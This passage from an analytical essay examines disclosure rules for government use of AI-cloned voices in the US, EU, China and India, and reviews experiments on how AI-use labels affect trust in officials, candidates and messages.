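The FCC also asked whether the notice would be useful given that callers must already identify themselves. New York's calls suggest that it would. The FCC raised other options, such as using a special tone or an icon instead of a spoken sentence, and letting people refuse AI-voiced calls while still receiving other recorded messages from the same caller.

The proposal would waive the consent and identification requirements for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use a synthetic voice to make their own calls. A legislator like Jennifer Wexton could then call constituents in her restored voice without meeting rules designed for mass calls. The distinction is sensible because the voice lets her take part in an ordinary conversation.

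In comments published by EPIC, a privacy organisation, consumer advocates went further and asked the FCC to require explicit consent whenever a call clones a specific person's voice. They also supported the notice during the call, and pointed out that many AI-voiced calls are simple messages, such as reminders of medical appointments. New York's calls fit both descriptions, since they were routine announcements in a specific person's cloned voice.

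By July 2026 the FCC had not added the notice to its requirements for artificial and prerecorded messages. In October 2025 the commissioners had approved a proposal to "simplify, streamline, or eliminate" several robocall rules, partly by changing the requirement to give a phone number, according to the lawyers Hutnik and Wainwright (2025).

Congress could itself require a notice. The QUIET Act (H.R. 1027) would make callers disclose when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human. H.R. 334 would write into law that AI-generated messages must identify the caller and give a telephone number or address. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) noted in May that the current Congress, which began in January 2025, had held no hearings specifically on robocalls.

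A disclosure rule would change the behaviour of city governments more than that of swindlers. The FCC has to refer unpaid fines to the Justice Department, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the department actively pursued two of the nine cases referred between January 2018 and November 2023. A criminal overseas therefore has little to fear from such a rule. A city will usually comply because it has lawyers, a budget and a known address.

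### Rules for the government's own speech

The REAL Act (H.R. 6571) is the bill that deals most directly with official speech. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 10 December 2025. The *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would require federal officials, including the president, to put a disclaimer on any content they publish that was created or manipulated with generative AI. Foster said that officials should not use AI in ways that mislead the public "purposefully or inadvertently" (Office of Congressman Bill Foster, *Foster, Sessions Introduce Bipartisan Bill Requiring Government Agencies to Label Content*, 2025). The requirement does not depend on intent or consent, so it would cover a voice clone that the official had authorised.

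The disclaimer would have to state in plain language that AI created or altered the content, and briefly explain both how it did so and the technology itself. These requirements seem written for a page or a screen, since the bill refers to informing "the reader", and two explanations are a lot to add to a short phone message. The White House budget office would have 180 days to set out suitable wording for each medium, but the bill would take effect after 90 days, so agencies might have to write their own disclaimers for three months.

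The most important exemption covers routine text that agency staff have reviewed. FedScoop's *Bipartisan House bill asks agencies to label AI-generated content* describes it as applying to any AI-generated content that staff have reviewed, but the bill limits it to text, so it doesn't cover cloned voices. An agency could use AI to translate a notice into Mandarin, have an employee check it and publish it without a label. If the agency then used a clone of its director's voice to read the notice aloud, the recording would need a label. The distinction is reasonable, because an employee can correct a bad translation but can't make it true that the director said the words.

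The bill also exempts internal communications, some classified material, minor changes such as cropping a picture, and posts on officials' personal accounts that have nothing to do with their duties. Its definition of generative AI may create another, unintended exemption. The definition covers systems that produce content "non-deterministically", which means the same input can lead to different results. Some speech software can produce identical audio every time it reads the same text, so an agency could argue that it falls outside the definition.

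The president, the vice president and the head of each agency would have to publish a yearly compliance audit. If an official released unlabelled content, the agency would have to retract it as far as possible, explain what went wrong and, where appropriate, send a corrected version to the same audience. Officials could face discipline, and contractors could lose their contracts. The duty to reach the same audience would be especially valuable for translated messages, because a correction to a Mandarin call would have to go to the people who heard the original call.

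But the REAL Act would not have applied to Adams, because it covers only the president, the vice president and federal agencies. The House referred it to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform the day it was introduced. It will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027. FedScoop noted that similar bills had made little progress.

Under a narrower California law, SB 896, passed in 2024, state agencies that use generative AI to communicate directly with people about government services and benefits must tell them so and explain how to reach a human employee. In audio communications, the notice must come at both the beginning and the end. The law applies only to state agencies, so a California mayor could send calls like Adams's without breaking it.

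AB 2905, also from 2024, deals with automated calls. California already required a live person to introduce many prerecorded messages and ask whether the listener would accept them. Since January 2025, that person must also disclose any use of an AI-generated voice. Some calls are exempt, such as those from schools to parents about attendance, and it is uncertain whether the law binds city governments. Neither Californian law makes an exception for people who clone their own voices. The live introduction also weakens the reason for using a cloned voice, since a Mandarin-speaking employee who introduces the mayor's message about a job fair could announce the fair instead.

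Members of Congress fall outside the REAL Act, but the House has had a rule on deepfakes since 2020. That year, the House Ethics Committee's memo *Intentional Use of Audio-Visual Distortions & Deep Fakes* warned members and staff that they may violate the House's code of conduct if they post deepfakes or other distortions "intended to mislead the public". It told them to make reasonable efforts to check material before posting it, and reminded members that they are responsible for what their staff do. The memo covers official messages as well as campaign ones, unlike the state election laws. *Members of the House Are on Notice* (Douek, Jurecic and Schulz, 2020) called it "a small but noteworthy step".

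The memo defines deepfakes as realistic "forgeries" generated with AI. That word hardly fits a message the member has approved in a clone of his or her own voice, but such a message could still be a distortion intended to mislead. A member who used cloned Spanish to make constituents think that he or she had learned the language would have trouble defending it. One who only wanted constituents to understand a notice about benefits would have a good defence, though it would weaken once the member learned that they believed he or she spoke Spanish. An announcement at the start that software had produced the voice would make it very hard to argue that the member meant to mislead anyone.

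## Labelling laws in the European Union, China and India

Since 2 August 2026, a mayor in the European Union who sends out calls like Adams's has probably had to tell listeners that the voice is AI-generated. The duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It isn't limited to election campaigns, so it covers a notice about a job fair, and it doesn't depend on whether the mayor agreed to the clone or meant to deceive anyone.

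The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. It adopted them on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but national regulators will probably follow them until the court rules.

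### Marks for machines and labels for people

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, as ElevenLabs does. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, and the Act's definition expressly includes public authorities. Providers must put a machine-readable mark in the output and give people a way to detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text. The European Commission adds that deployers can't rely on the provider's mark, such as an audio watermark, because people must be able to see or hear the label without special tools.

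The town remains the deployer even if contractors run the software for it, and the press officer who types in the script is not separately responsible. A client that orders an advertisement from an agency is not a deployer if it has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI. A mayor's office could hardly use that exception, because someone has to ask the mayor for permission to clone his or her voice.

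The Act also covers foreign deployers if they foresee that people in the EU will see or hear the result, and the Commission gives posting a deepfake on the open internet as an example. Yokosuka's English-speaking avatar might fall under the Act if the city published it today, while New York's calls to its own residents would not. A European regulator seems unlikely to pursue a Japanese city over such a video.

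The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a July amendment, changed the timetable for providers. According to the law firm Reed Smith, providers whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December to add their marks. Deployers got no extra time, but deepfakes made before 2 August need no label. For text, the rule depends on the date of publication rather than the date of creation. A town that generated a message in a cloned voice in July and first sent it in September apparently owed its listeners no notice, although text that a chatbot wrote in July might have needed one if it was first published in September.

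Article 50 also requires providers to make sure people know when they are conversing with an AI system. A recorded announcement isn't a conversation, because it can't respond to the listener. If software answered residents' questions in the mayor's voice, the provider would have to meet this duty and the town would still have to label the voice.

### Whether a mayor's authorised clone is a deepfake

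Suppose the mayor of an Austrian town speaks no Turkish, and the town phones Turkish-speaking residents about help with their rent, using a clone of her voice. Whether the call needs a label depends on the Act's definition of a deepfake, which the European Commission breaks into four parts:

1. **Resemblance.** The content must be highly similar to its subject on an objective comparison, though not identical. A good clone qualifies. One as garbled as New York's Yiddish call might not.
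2. **Existence.** The subject must exist. The mayor does, but the Commission also includes people who could plausibly exist.
3. **Kind of subject.** The Act lists persons, objects, places, entities and events. The Commission counts a person's voice as part of the person.
4. **False appearance.** The content "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

The first three parts of the definition are easy to satisfy, so any dispute would be about false appearance. The Commission treats content as authentic if its source or creation process is what it purports to be, including whether real people took part. Truthfulness concerns the facts. A false appearance of either authenticity or truthfulness is enough, so the call can be a deepfake even if it gives the correct deadline for rent applications. The town could reply that the call purports to come from the mayor's office, and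 that it does. But a voice that says "this is your mayor" in Turkish also purports to be the mayor speaking, which is untrue. In Goffman's terms, the call misrepresents its animator but not its principal.

The test is objective and requires no intent to deceive. Whether Adams had to label the calls would not depend on what he wanted Mandarin speakers to believe, although that question matters to philosophers of deception. Reed Smith also advises companies that consent and cleared rights have "no bearing" on whether content is a deepfake, and that a realistic synthetic voice-over may need disclosure even when everyone involved has authorised it.

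The Commission also does not judge false appearance by the average listener. If a town can foresee that elderly people or people who know little about AI will hear the call, it may be enough that the voice would mislead them. The Commission does consider what the audience expects, so the duty to label clones could lapse as people get used to them. If every Turkish speaker in town assumed that mayors use software for such calls, for example, the calls would no longer be deepfakes. But the people slowest to learn this count too, so the duty would last longer than under an average-listener test.

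Three of the Commission's examples of deepfakes are close to the Austrian call. One is audio in which clones of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters discuss the news. The Commission doesn't mention consent, but a newspaper would normally clone its own presenters with their agreement. Another is a video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech, though the Commission doesn't say who made it or why. The most useful example is a video in which a realistic avatar of a company's chief executive congratulates employees on the year's results. The Commission classes it as a deepfake even though the executive very likely gave permission and the message is friendly and probably sincere.

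The example of the chief executive's avatar does not appear in the list of deepfakes in the European Commission's May consultation draft, *Bozza linee guida Commissione UE sugli obblighi di trasparenza dellAI Act* (2026). In June, eight media associations, including the European Broadcasting Union, complained in their *Joint Letter To EVP Virkkunen AI Labelling and Transparency Guidelines* (2026) that the draft's definition was too broad. The Commission then added the chief executive to the list. The Austrian mayor's clone does not seem to differ from her avatar in any way that would help the town. The mayor's clone gives the stronger false impression, since the executive presumably knows the language her avatar speaks.

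A mayor's authorised clone is therefore very probably covered. Under the Commission's reading, a town that used a stock synthetic voice, which imitates nobody, might also have to label the call unless the voice was obviously robotic. A realistic stock voice resembles a person who could plausibly exist, and a listener may wrongly think that a human being recorded the message. The media associations argue that the Commission departs from the Act by treating "existing" as if it meant "realistic". They are probably right on this point, because the Act's word doesn't cover a person who merely could exist. If the Court of Justice agreed with them, stock voices might escape the duty, but the mayor's clone would not.

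The rules for private citizens are also odd. In the May draft, the Commission wrote that someone who made a deepfake of the local mayor to criticise town policy, and shared it publicly, would have to label it. The Commission dropped this example from the final version, which excludes deepfakes that individuals share on social media in a personal capacity. So under the AI Act, a resident may not have to label a deepfake of the mayor saying things she never said, while the mayor has to label an AI-generated voice speaking words she approved. The resident's unlabelled fake is more likely to do harm, although it is fair to expect more of a public office than of a private citizen. Other laws, such as those protecting a person's voice and image, still apply to the resident.

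### Dubbing

The Guidelines never mention dubbing, which is surprising because video platforms dub speeches automatically. The most relevant passages support different conclusions about whether dubbing creates a deepfake. The European Commission accepts that minor changes to existing content don't create one, and gives "improving accessibility" as one example. A town that dubbed the mayor's German speech into Turkish could say it had only made the speech more accessible.

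But the Commission seems to have smaller changes in mind. It says that a radio broadcast isn't a deepfake if AI adjusts the volume or removes noise without altering the words or the speakers' way of speaking, whereas dubbing replaces every word. In its advice to providers, the Commission exempts translations of text from machine-readable marking but lists realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the substantial changes that require it. AI dubbing with a voice clone involves both, and it would be odd if the exemption for translating text also covered the speech.

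The better reading is that a dub in the speaker's cloned voice needs a label unless the audience can already tell what it is hearing. The AI interpreting at Modi's speech in Varanasi would not need one, because listeners could see and hear him speaking Hindi. A mayor's Turkish clip on social media would, because viewers don't see or hear the original speech, and the mayor's lips may have been redrawn to match the dub. Until a regulator or a court decides the point, a town loses very little by labelling its dubs.

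### One message in three forms

The Austrian town could send its notice about rent in several ways. Its duties change with each, although the words stay the same.

| Form of the Turkish message | Must the provider add a machine-readable mark? | Must the town tell the public about AI? |
|---|---|---|
| AI translation published as text after human review | No | No |
| The same text read aloud by an employee | No | No |
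| The same text in a clone of the mayor's voice | Yes | Yes, very probably |

The final Guidelines exempt AI translations of text from the provider's mark, though the May draft had required one. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) still lists translations as not exempt, as the draft did, while Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* correctly reports the exemption.

The town's own duty to label text is separate. Deployers must disclose AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, which include public services. They need not do so if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission gives the example of a reviewed translation of a human-written article. A person with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and check the facts. Checking only the spelling is not enough. The town must also make public who is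 responsible. It loses the exemption if software substantially rewrites the text after the review.

If a clone of the mayor's voice reads the approved translation, the audio is a deepfake and must be labelled. Careful review of the translation doesn't remove this requirement, because the exemption for reviewed content covers only text. No label is needed when an employee reads the translation over the phone, since AI hasn't generated the audio. Where a notice is required, listeners must be able to hear it no later than when they first hear the content. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detailed instructions for audio.

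In their letter, the media associations make the best argument against treating the clone differently. They warn that labelling large amounts of harmless content will make people stop noticing labels and make reliable material look suspect. A Turkish speaker might reasonably trust the town's checked message less after hearing the word "AI", though the employee's recording of the same words carries no warning.

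Even so, the distinction between the clone and the employee is justified, as is the REAL Act's limit on its exemption for reviewed text, because no review can make it true that the mayor said the words. The employee's recording doesn't suggest that the mayor said them. The associations object to labels that stay on screen or recur through a long broadcast, and the Commission does want further notices where people are likely to tune in late. The town doesn't have this problem, because a recorded phone message lasts perhaps half a minute and every listener hears it from the start, so one sentence is enough.

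The rules are harder to defend when nobody has checked the translation. The town would then have to label the written notice, but apparently not a phone call in which an employee read out the same words, because the rule on text covers written characters and the rule on deepfakes covers AI-generated sound and pictures. A person who relies on the call because they read poorly would get less warning of a possible mistake than someone who can read the notice. For a message about rent, whether anyone checked the Turkish matters more than whose voice it is in, but Article 50 doesn't require the town to tell listeners that the translation is unchecked, even when it labels the cloned voice.

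### Assistive and custom voices

Some disabled people communicate through devices that speak for them (augmentative and alternative communication), and others use a custom neural voice, a type of voice clone. The European Commission exempts providers from adding a machine-readable mark to this kind of output when the technology only transforms "authentic human input" and allows a disabled person to communicate. The Commission reasons that the technology doesn't change the meaning.

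That reason would also cover a clone that reads out the mayor's German script word for word in German. Yet the Commission lists realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the changes that require a mark. The two examples are consistent only if the exemption depends on the person's disability and their own input, as well as on preserving the meaning. The Austrian mayor can't use the exemption, because she needs the clone only for a foreign language and the message came from her staff.

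The exemption covers only the provider's duty to mark, and Article 50 has no matching exception to the deployer's duty to label. The Commission states that the duty to label deepfakes applies in addition to the duty to mark them. A legislator in an EU country who spoke in a restored voice, as Jane Campbell did in London, therefore could not assume that a voice exempt from marking is also exempt from labelling. She would have to consider whether it falsely appears authentic, since a listener could think she was producing the sound herself. She also could not rely on the exclusion for personal use, because speaking in parliament is part of her job.

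Campbell's spoken introduction would satisfy Article 50 on either reading. Repeating it before every remark in a committee meeting would be a burden her colleagues don't have, and the voice no longer misleads anyone once everyone in the room knows about it. Because the Commission considers context and audience, a single introduction could be enough. A clear exemption for disabled speakers in the rules for deployers would be better, because people who need a device to talk shouldn't have to consult a lawyer about using it.

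### Fines

A deployer or provider that breaks Article 50 can face a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The limit for the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies is €750,000, which would apply if the Commission published an unlabelled clone of a commissioner's voice. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the rules against EU institutions, while national market surveillance authorities handle most other cases, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains.

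The Austrian town might pay no fine, because Article 99 of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, lets each member state decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies. Towns in different member states could therefore face quite different consequences for the same unlabelled call. The duty to label is the same in every member state, and anyone who thinks a town has broken it can complain to the regulator. A fine paid out of local taxes would fall partly on the residents the town had misled. An order to call them again with a correction, like the one the REAL Act would require of American federal agencies, would help them more.

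### China's two kinds of label

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies. Like Article 50, the Measures require both a label that people can perceive and a machine-readable mark in the file. In China, the company that provides the AI service must add both, whereas in the EU the provider adds the mark and the deployer adds the label.

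The visible or audible notice is mandatory for services that could confuse the public, including those that synthesise or imitate human voices. For audio, the provider can put a spoken notice or a rhythmic signal at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle, although someone who hangs up early will miss a notice at the end. The accompanying national standard sets the rhythm as short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI", but few people who answer the phone will know Morse code. By contrast, the European Commission advises that when AI systems converse with people, tones can support a spoken notice but are not sufficient alone.

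Users who publish AI-generated content through an online platform must also declare it and use the platform's labelling function. A user can ask the AI company for a file without the audible notice, but the company must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling it, and the company must keep records for at least six months. Platforms check the hidden information in uploaded files and add their own warnings.

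The measures do not exempt government bodies, and the 2022 rules they build on define users as organisations as well as individuals. They therefore seem to cover a city government that posts a clip of its mayor's cloned voice. Whether they cover a phone call is less clear, because the user's duty applies to content published through online services. A city that obtained an unlabelled file and played it over the telephone might have no clear duty to disclose that the voice was AI-generated.

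### India's rules for intermediaries

India amended its Information Technology Rules in February 2026 to cover "synthetically generated information", which includes computer-generated or altered audio that appears real and portrays a person in a way people are likely to take for genuine. As in the EU, a voice clone is covered even if the person consented and the intentions are good. Services that let people create such material must label it prominently, which for audio means a spoken disclosure before the content starts. The government's earlier draft would have required the notice to fill the first tenth of the recording, or three minutes of a half-hour speech, but the final rules dropped that requirement.

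Large social media platforms must also ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, take technical steps to check the answer and label any that are. The rules exclude the use of computers solely to improve accessibility or translation, provided this doesn't generate or alter any material part of the underlying audio or video. Subtitles on a minister's speech clearly qualify for this exclusion, but a Tamil dub in the minister's cloned voice probably doesn't, since all of its speech is newly generated.

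These duties fall on intermediaries, the companies that carry other people's content or give them tools to make it. A ministry that uploads a cloned speech has to answer the platform's question like any other user, but the rules, unlike Article 50, don't make the ministry itself responsible for a label. That leaves a gap for anyone who makes the material privately. The Ideaz Factory altered Manoj Tiwari's Haryanvi video with its own software, and his party shared it in WhatsApp groups. A firm that did the same today for one client might not count as an intermediary, and WhatsApp probably wouldn't have to inspect private messages it can't read.

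## How disclosure affects trust

Labelling laws assume that people should know when software has produced a voice. An official who has to add the label may worry more about losing the public's trust. In most experiments, people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI, though the size of the drop depends on the task and on what people compare the AI's work to.

No published experiment appears to have tested the practice behind the New York dispute, having an official's cloned voice speak a language the official doesn't know. Researchers have tested letters from legislators, campaign advertisements, health messages, news articles and workplace messages, mostly in writing. Their results suggest that Mandarin speakers would have trusted Adams somewhat less if the calls had mentioned the software, but don't reliably show how much less.

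### Legislators and candidates

The most reassuring evidence for officials comes from two experiments by Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch of Cornell University, which The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) describes. In the first, participants judged four replies from a legislator to a constituent's query. A person wrote one with AI support, and AI generated another under close human oversight and a third alone. The fourth was either an ordinary human reply or generic boilerplate. Kreps and Jakesch told some participants, but not others, which replies AI had drafted. All participants then rated the statement "the legislator can be trusted".

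Boilerplate replies earned little trust. Replies that involved AI earned more, particularly when a person had also worked on them. A second experiment compared relevant AI replies with irrelevant ones, which language models of the time produced more often. The GovLab gives no sample sizes and doesn't separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of a relevant answer, so the experiments can't show that disclosure did no harm to trust. They do suggest that trust depends on what the AI message replaces. A Mandarin speaker who would otherwise get a call in English may well think better of a city that sends a labelled clone, but the clone wouldn't have that advantage over a recording by a Mandarin-speaking employee.

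Candidates seem to fare worse when their campaign materials disclose the use of AI. In *Is this candidate for real?* (2026), Matthew Dempsey found that voters who saw such a disclosure thought the candidates less authentic and less trustworthy. This is according to a summary in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026), which doesn't give the size of the drop.

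Researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested the notices that Michigan and Florida prescribe. Scott Brennen, who led the work, described it in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). About a thousand people, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, watched two ads for invented candidates for county commission. Some saw Michigan's notice that the video "has been manipulated by technical means", some saw Florida's, which named generative AI, and some saw no notice. They then rated the candidates' appeal and trustworthiness and the ads' accuracy.

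The notices lowered people's opinions of candidates from their own party and those with no stated party. Opinions of the other party's candidates did not clearly change, probably because they were already low. In attack advertisements, the notice hurt the attacker but did not affect the person attacked. Wording also mattered, since most people who read Michigan's notice guessed that someone had used ordinary video editing.

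Brennen called the effects "pretty small", partly because many viewers never noticed the label. If only half the viewers noticed it, its average effect would be about half its effect on those who did. A sentence spoken at the start of a phone call is much harder to miss than a line of text on a video, so it could hurt a mayor more than these labels hurt the candidates.

The American Association of Political Consultants Foundation found a similar "disclaimer effect", according to *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* in Campaigns and Elections. Viewers became more sceptical of an advertisement with an AI disclaimer even if nothing in it was made with AI. Larger type had a stronger effect, while viewers often missed small type. Political consultants have an interest in evidence against disclaimers, but the result agrees with the university's.

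### Colleagues, health agencies and newspapers

The largest set of experiments has little to do with politics. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. People consistently trusted someone who disclosed using AI less than someone who said nothing about it. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that in these experiments students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that AI had done the grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%.

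Trust fell even when the discloser said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed it. It also made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so an official can't expect to avoid the loss of trust by explaining that the law requires the notice. But trust fell further when someone else revealed the use of AI, so the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) suggests that being upfront may be the better policy.

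Schilke and Reimann looked for the reasons in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half were also told that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their average trust in the director was 2.38, compared with 2.81 among the others. The gap is moderate, a little under half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread), but with 94 people the estimate is imprecise. They found the same pattern in a second experiment.

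Participants who knew the director had used ChatGPT also thought the director's way of working was less typical and the director was less committed to the job and less authentic. Listeners seem to infer commitment from a politician's good Spanish, so disclosing a voice clone could remove that benefit as well as add a penalty. However, a dismissal letter is an extreme case. Many people would find it callous to let a chatbot fire someone, but few would feel that way about a job-fair notice. The director was also a stranger to the participants, whereas most New Yorkers already have an opinion of their mayor.

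A city's announcement is more like the messages in Long (2025), *The disclosure dilemma*, an experiment with 1,500 people. Those who learned at the start that AI had generated a public health message found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. Those who found out only afterwards trusted the source substantially less and thought it less transparent. Audiences did not suspect AI in professional-quality messages, so hiding its use took little effort.

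The loss of learning is the most worrying result for language access, because a notice that made people forget where the job fair was would do real harm. The loss might be smaller on the phone, since a call with one date and one address usually contains less to remember than a health message, but a city can't assume that. It could test this by putting the notice in a trial call and asking people a day later where the event was.

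Labeling a message as AI-generated doesn't necessarily make people reject it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed policy arguments to 1,601 Americans. Of the participants who saw a label naming AI or a human as the author, 94.6% believed it, but the researchers found no evidence that the AI label made the arguments less persuasive. Older people, however, reacted more negatively to AI labels than to human ones. Similarly, someone could think less of the mayor for using a voice clone and still go to the hiring hall.

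### How much to tell people

If a short disclosure reduces trust, a more detailed one might restore it. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, using news articles that had all been written with ChatGPT's help. They recruited 40 people on and around a research campus and excluded six who had missed or not read a disclosure. Everyone first read four articles with no disclosure. One group then read eight articles with a one-line AI disclosure. The other read eight with a paragraph that described what AI had done, confirmed that a person had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

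| Average result | No disclosure | One line | Detailed paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in the news outlet, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Share willing to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Requests to see an article's source, per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The one-line disclosure did not measurably reduce trust in the outlet, while the paragraph-long disclosure reduced trust in lifestyle articles and seemed to put off subscribers. The subscription result is fragile because, judging from the reported figures, only 18 people saw the longer disclosure. The clearest drop, for articles that AI had largely written, rested on four subscribers among those 18. Boredom could also have contributed, because the articles without disclosure always came first.

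Even so, 22 of the 34 participants said they preferred the detailed version, and 11 preferred the single line. People evidently want information that may lower their trust. Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds* reports that the New York University participants also wanted disclaimers whenever an advertisement used AI, even innocuously. An office that judged its notices only by how much trust they preserved would give people less information than they want.

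Telling listeners that a voice is synthetic may sometimes help the speaker. *Anonymization of Voices in Spaces for Civic Dialogue* (2024) examined personal stories in which software had replaced the speakers' voices to hide their identities, which some listeners knew and others didn't. One who didn't know complained that "there wasn't much emotion there" and concluded that the story was mostly made up. Listeners who knew more often praised the emotion in the voice, perhaps because they expected less from it. These comments don't measure a gain in trust, and the voices were deliberately not the speakers' own. But a mayor's cloned voice can also sound flat in an unfamiliar language, and a listener who doesn't know why may decide that the mayor is bored or insincere.

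### What campaigns disclose in practice

Campaigns rarely risk disclosing their use of AI. In a study published in November 2026, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected material from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates for American office between 2023 and 2025. They took text and images from campaign websites and X, and text from emails. They used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check whether AI had written the text, and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, to check the images. The tools flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1% of about 105,000 images.

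There was almost no disclosure. About 900 of the flagged text samples came from websites, but a search of all the website text found only one notice, which said that the site contained AI-made content but didn't say which content. The researchers also checked 505 posts on X with flagged images and found no disclosure from either the candidate or the platform.

The figure for text is more reliable because independent tests have found that Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI. The image detector is much less accurate. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested it on 340 images from an earlier study, half of them AI-generated. Going by that study's labels, it missed about a third of the AI images and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others. At that false-positive rate, it would flag more than 6.1% of a collection with no AI images. It presumably makes fewer mistakes with campaign photographs,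 but some of those 505 posts may have contained no AI-generated content to disclose.

Detectors also miss a lot of AI use. The software flagged nothing from about half of the 129 candidates who had declared spending on AI tools in campaign finance reports. Many had bought tools for tasks such as organising phone calls, which don't affect a campaign's text. Others may have edited the AI's drafts enough to escape detection.

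Most of this nondisclosure was probably legal, because most state laws require labels only on deceptive material. Candidates covered by a state law on AI in elections did not use measurably less AI overall. Those running for federal office used slightly less, but the researchers caution that the laws may not be the reason.

The study cannot be used to estimate how often officials use unlabelled voice clones. It covered no audio or video, and it excluded government websites and text in languages other than English. New York's calls would therefore have been outside its scope.

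In a survey described in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, only 20% of Republican campaign consultants, 11% of Democratic ones and 6% of nonpartisan ones said it would be ethical to make a whole advertisement with AI and not tell the public. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that candidates don't disclose their use of AI because they expect voters to punish them for disclosing it.

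### When silence pays

The experiments suggest that officials lose more trust when they are found out than when they disclose. An official might still choose silence, because disclosure is certain to lose some trust and discovery may never happen. Let *d* be the trust lost by labeling the voice as AI-generated, *e* the trust lost if an unlabeled voice is exposed, and *p* the chance of exposure. The expected loss from silence is *p* × *e*, so silence is tempting when *p* × *e* is less than *d*.

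Suppose, with invented numbers, that labeling an AI-generated voice lowers trust in a mayor by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and being caught using one without a label lowers it by 20. If the chance of being caught is 10%, a mayor who doesn't disclose loses an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, less than the 5 lost by labeling. Although being caught does four times as much damage as the label, not disclosing loses less trust on average until the chance of being caught reaches 25%.

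Repeated calls strengthen the case for disclosure. If each of ten campaigns of calls carries a separate 10% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 65%, and a mayor who stays silent loses an average of 13 points of trust. A mayor who would lose 5 points only once, when residents first learn about the clone, should then disclose it. Fines raise the cost of exposure, and inspections make it more likely. A state could also require its cities to publish their recorded calls, which New York City at first refused to do.

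Adams volunteered to reporters that the calls used an AI-generated voice, but this could reduce trust in him only among residents who heard the news. For calls in Mandarin or Yiddish, *p* is therefore the chance that the news reaches speakers of those languages. This means an official risks least by misleading the residents who are most cut off from the English-language press.

The calculation so far also leaves out the effect on other officials. Suppose that exposure lowers trust in each of 40 other officials in the area by one point, because residents start to doubt their voices too.

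| Expected loss of trust, in points | Label the call | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor | 5 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |
| 40 other officials | 0 | 0.1 × 40 = 4 |
| Total | 5 | 6 |

For officials as a group, not disclosing an AI-generated voice is now worse than disclosing it, but for the mayor it is still better. This is a familiar argument for regulation, since the person who decides doesn't bear most of the harm.

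There is some evidence that suspicion spreads this way. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed some of them to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. A scandal over one mayor's voice clone could lead residents to believe that official voices are also a mix of human and AI. They would then suspect officials who recorded their own words, and dishonest officials could more easily dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

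When only some items carry a credibility warning, people believe the others more, according to research reviewed in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. If half the mayors in a region label their clones, an unlabelled clone may therefore sound more genuine than before. Voluntary disclosure could thus reward the mayors who don't take part, which is another reason to require disclosure from all officials and enforce it.

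### Unfair bias or useful information

A mayor who loses trust by being honest about using AI could fairly ask whether listeners are being reasonable. Much of the evidence suggests prejudice. The political consultants' disclaimers lowered trust in advertisements that contained no AI, and Schilke and Reimann's participants read the same dismissal letter whether or not they knew about ChatGPT. In a study reported by 404 Media, 948 people in the UK judged AI imitations of politicians' answers on a well-known debate programme to be more authentic, coherent and relevant than the real answers. If people like AI's work until they learn where it came from, the label seems to turn them against a useful tool for no good reason.

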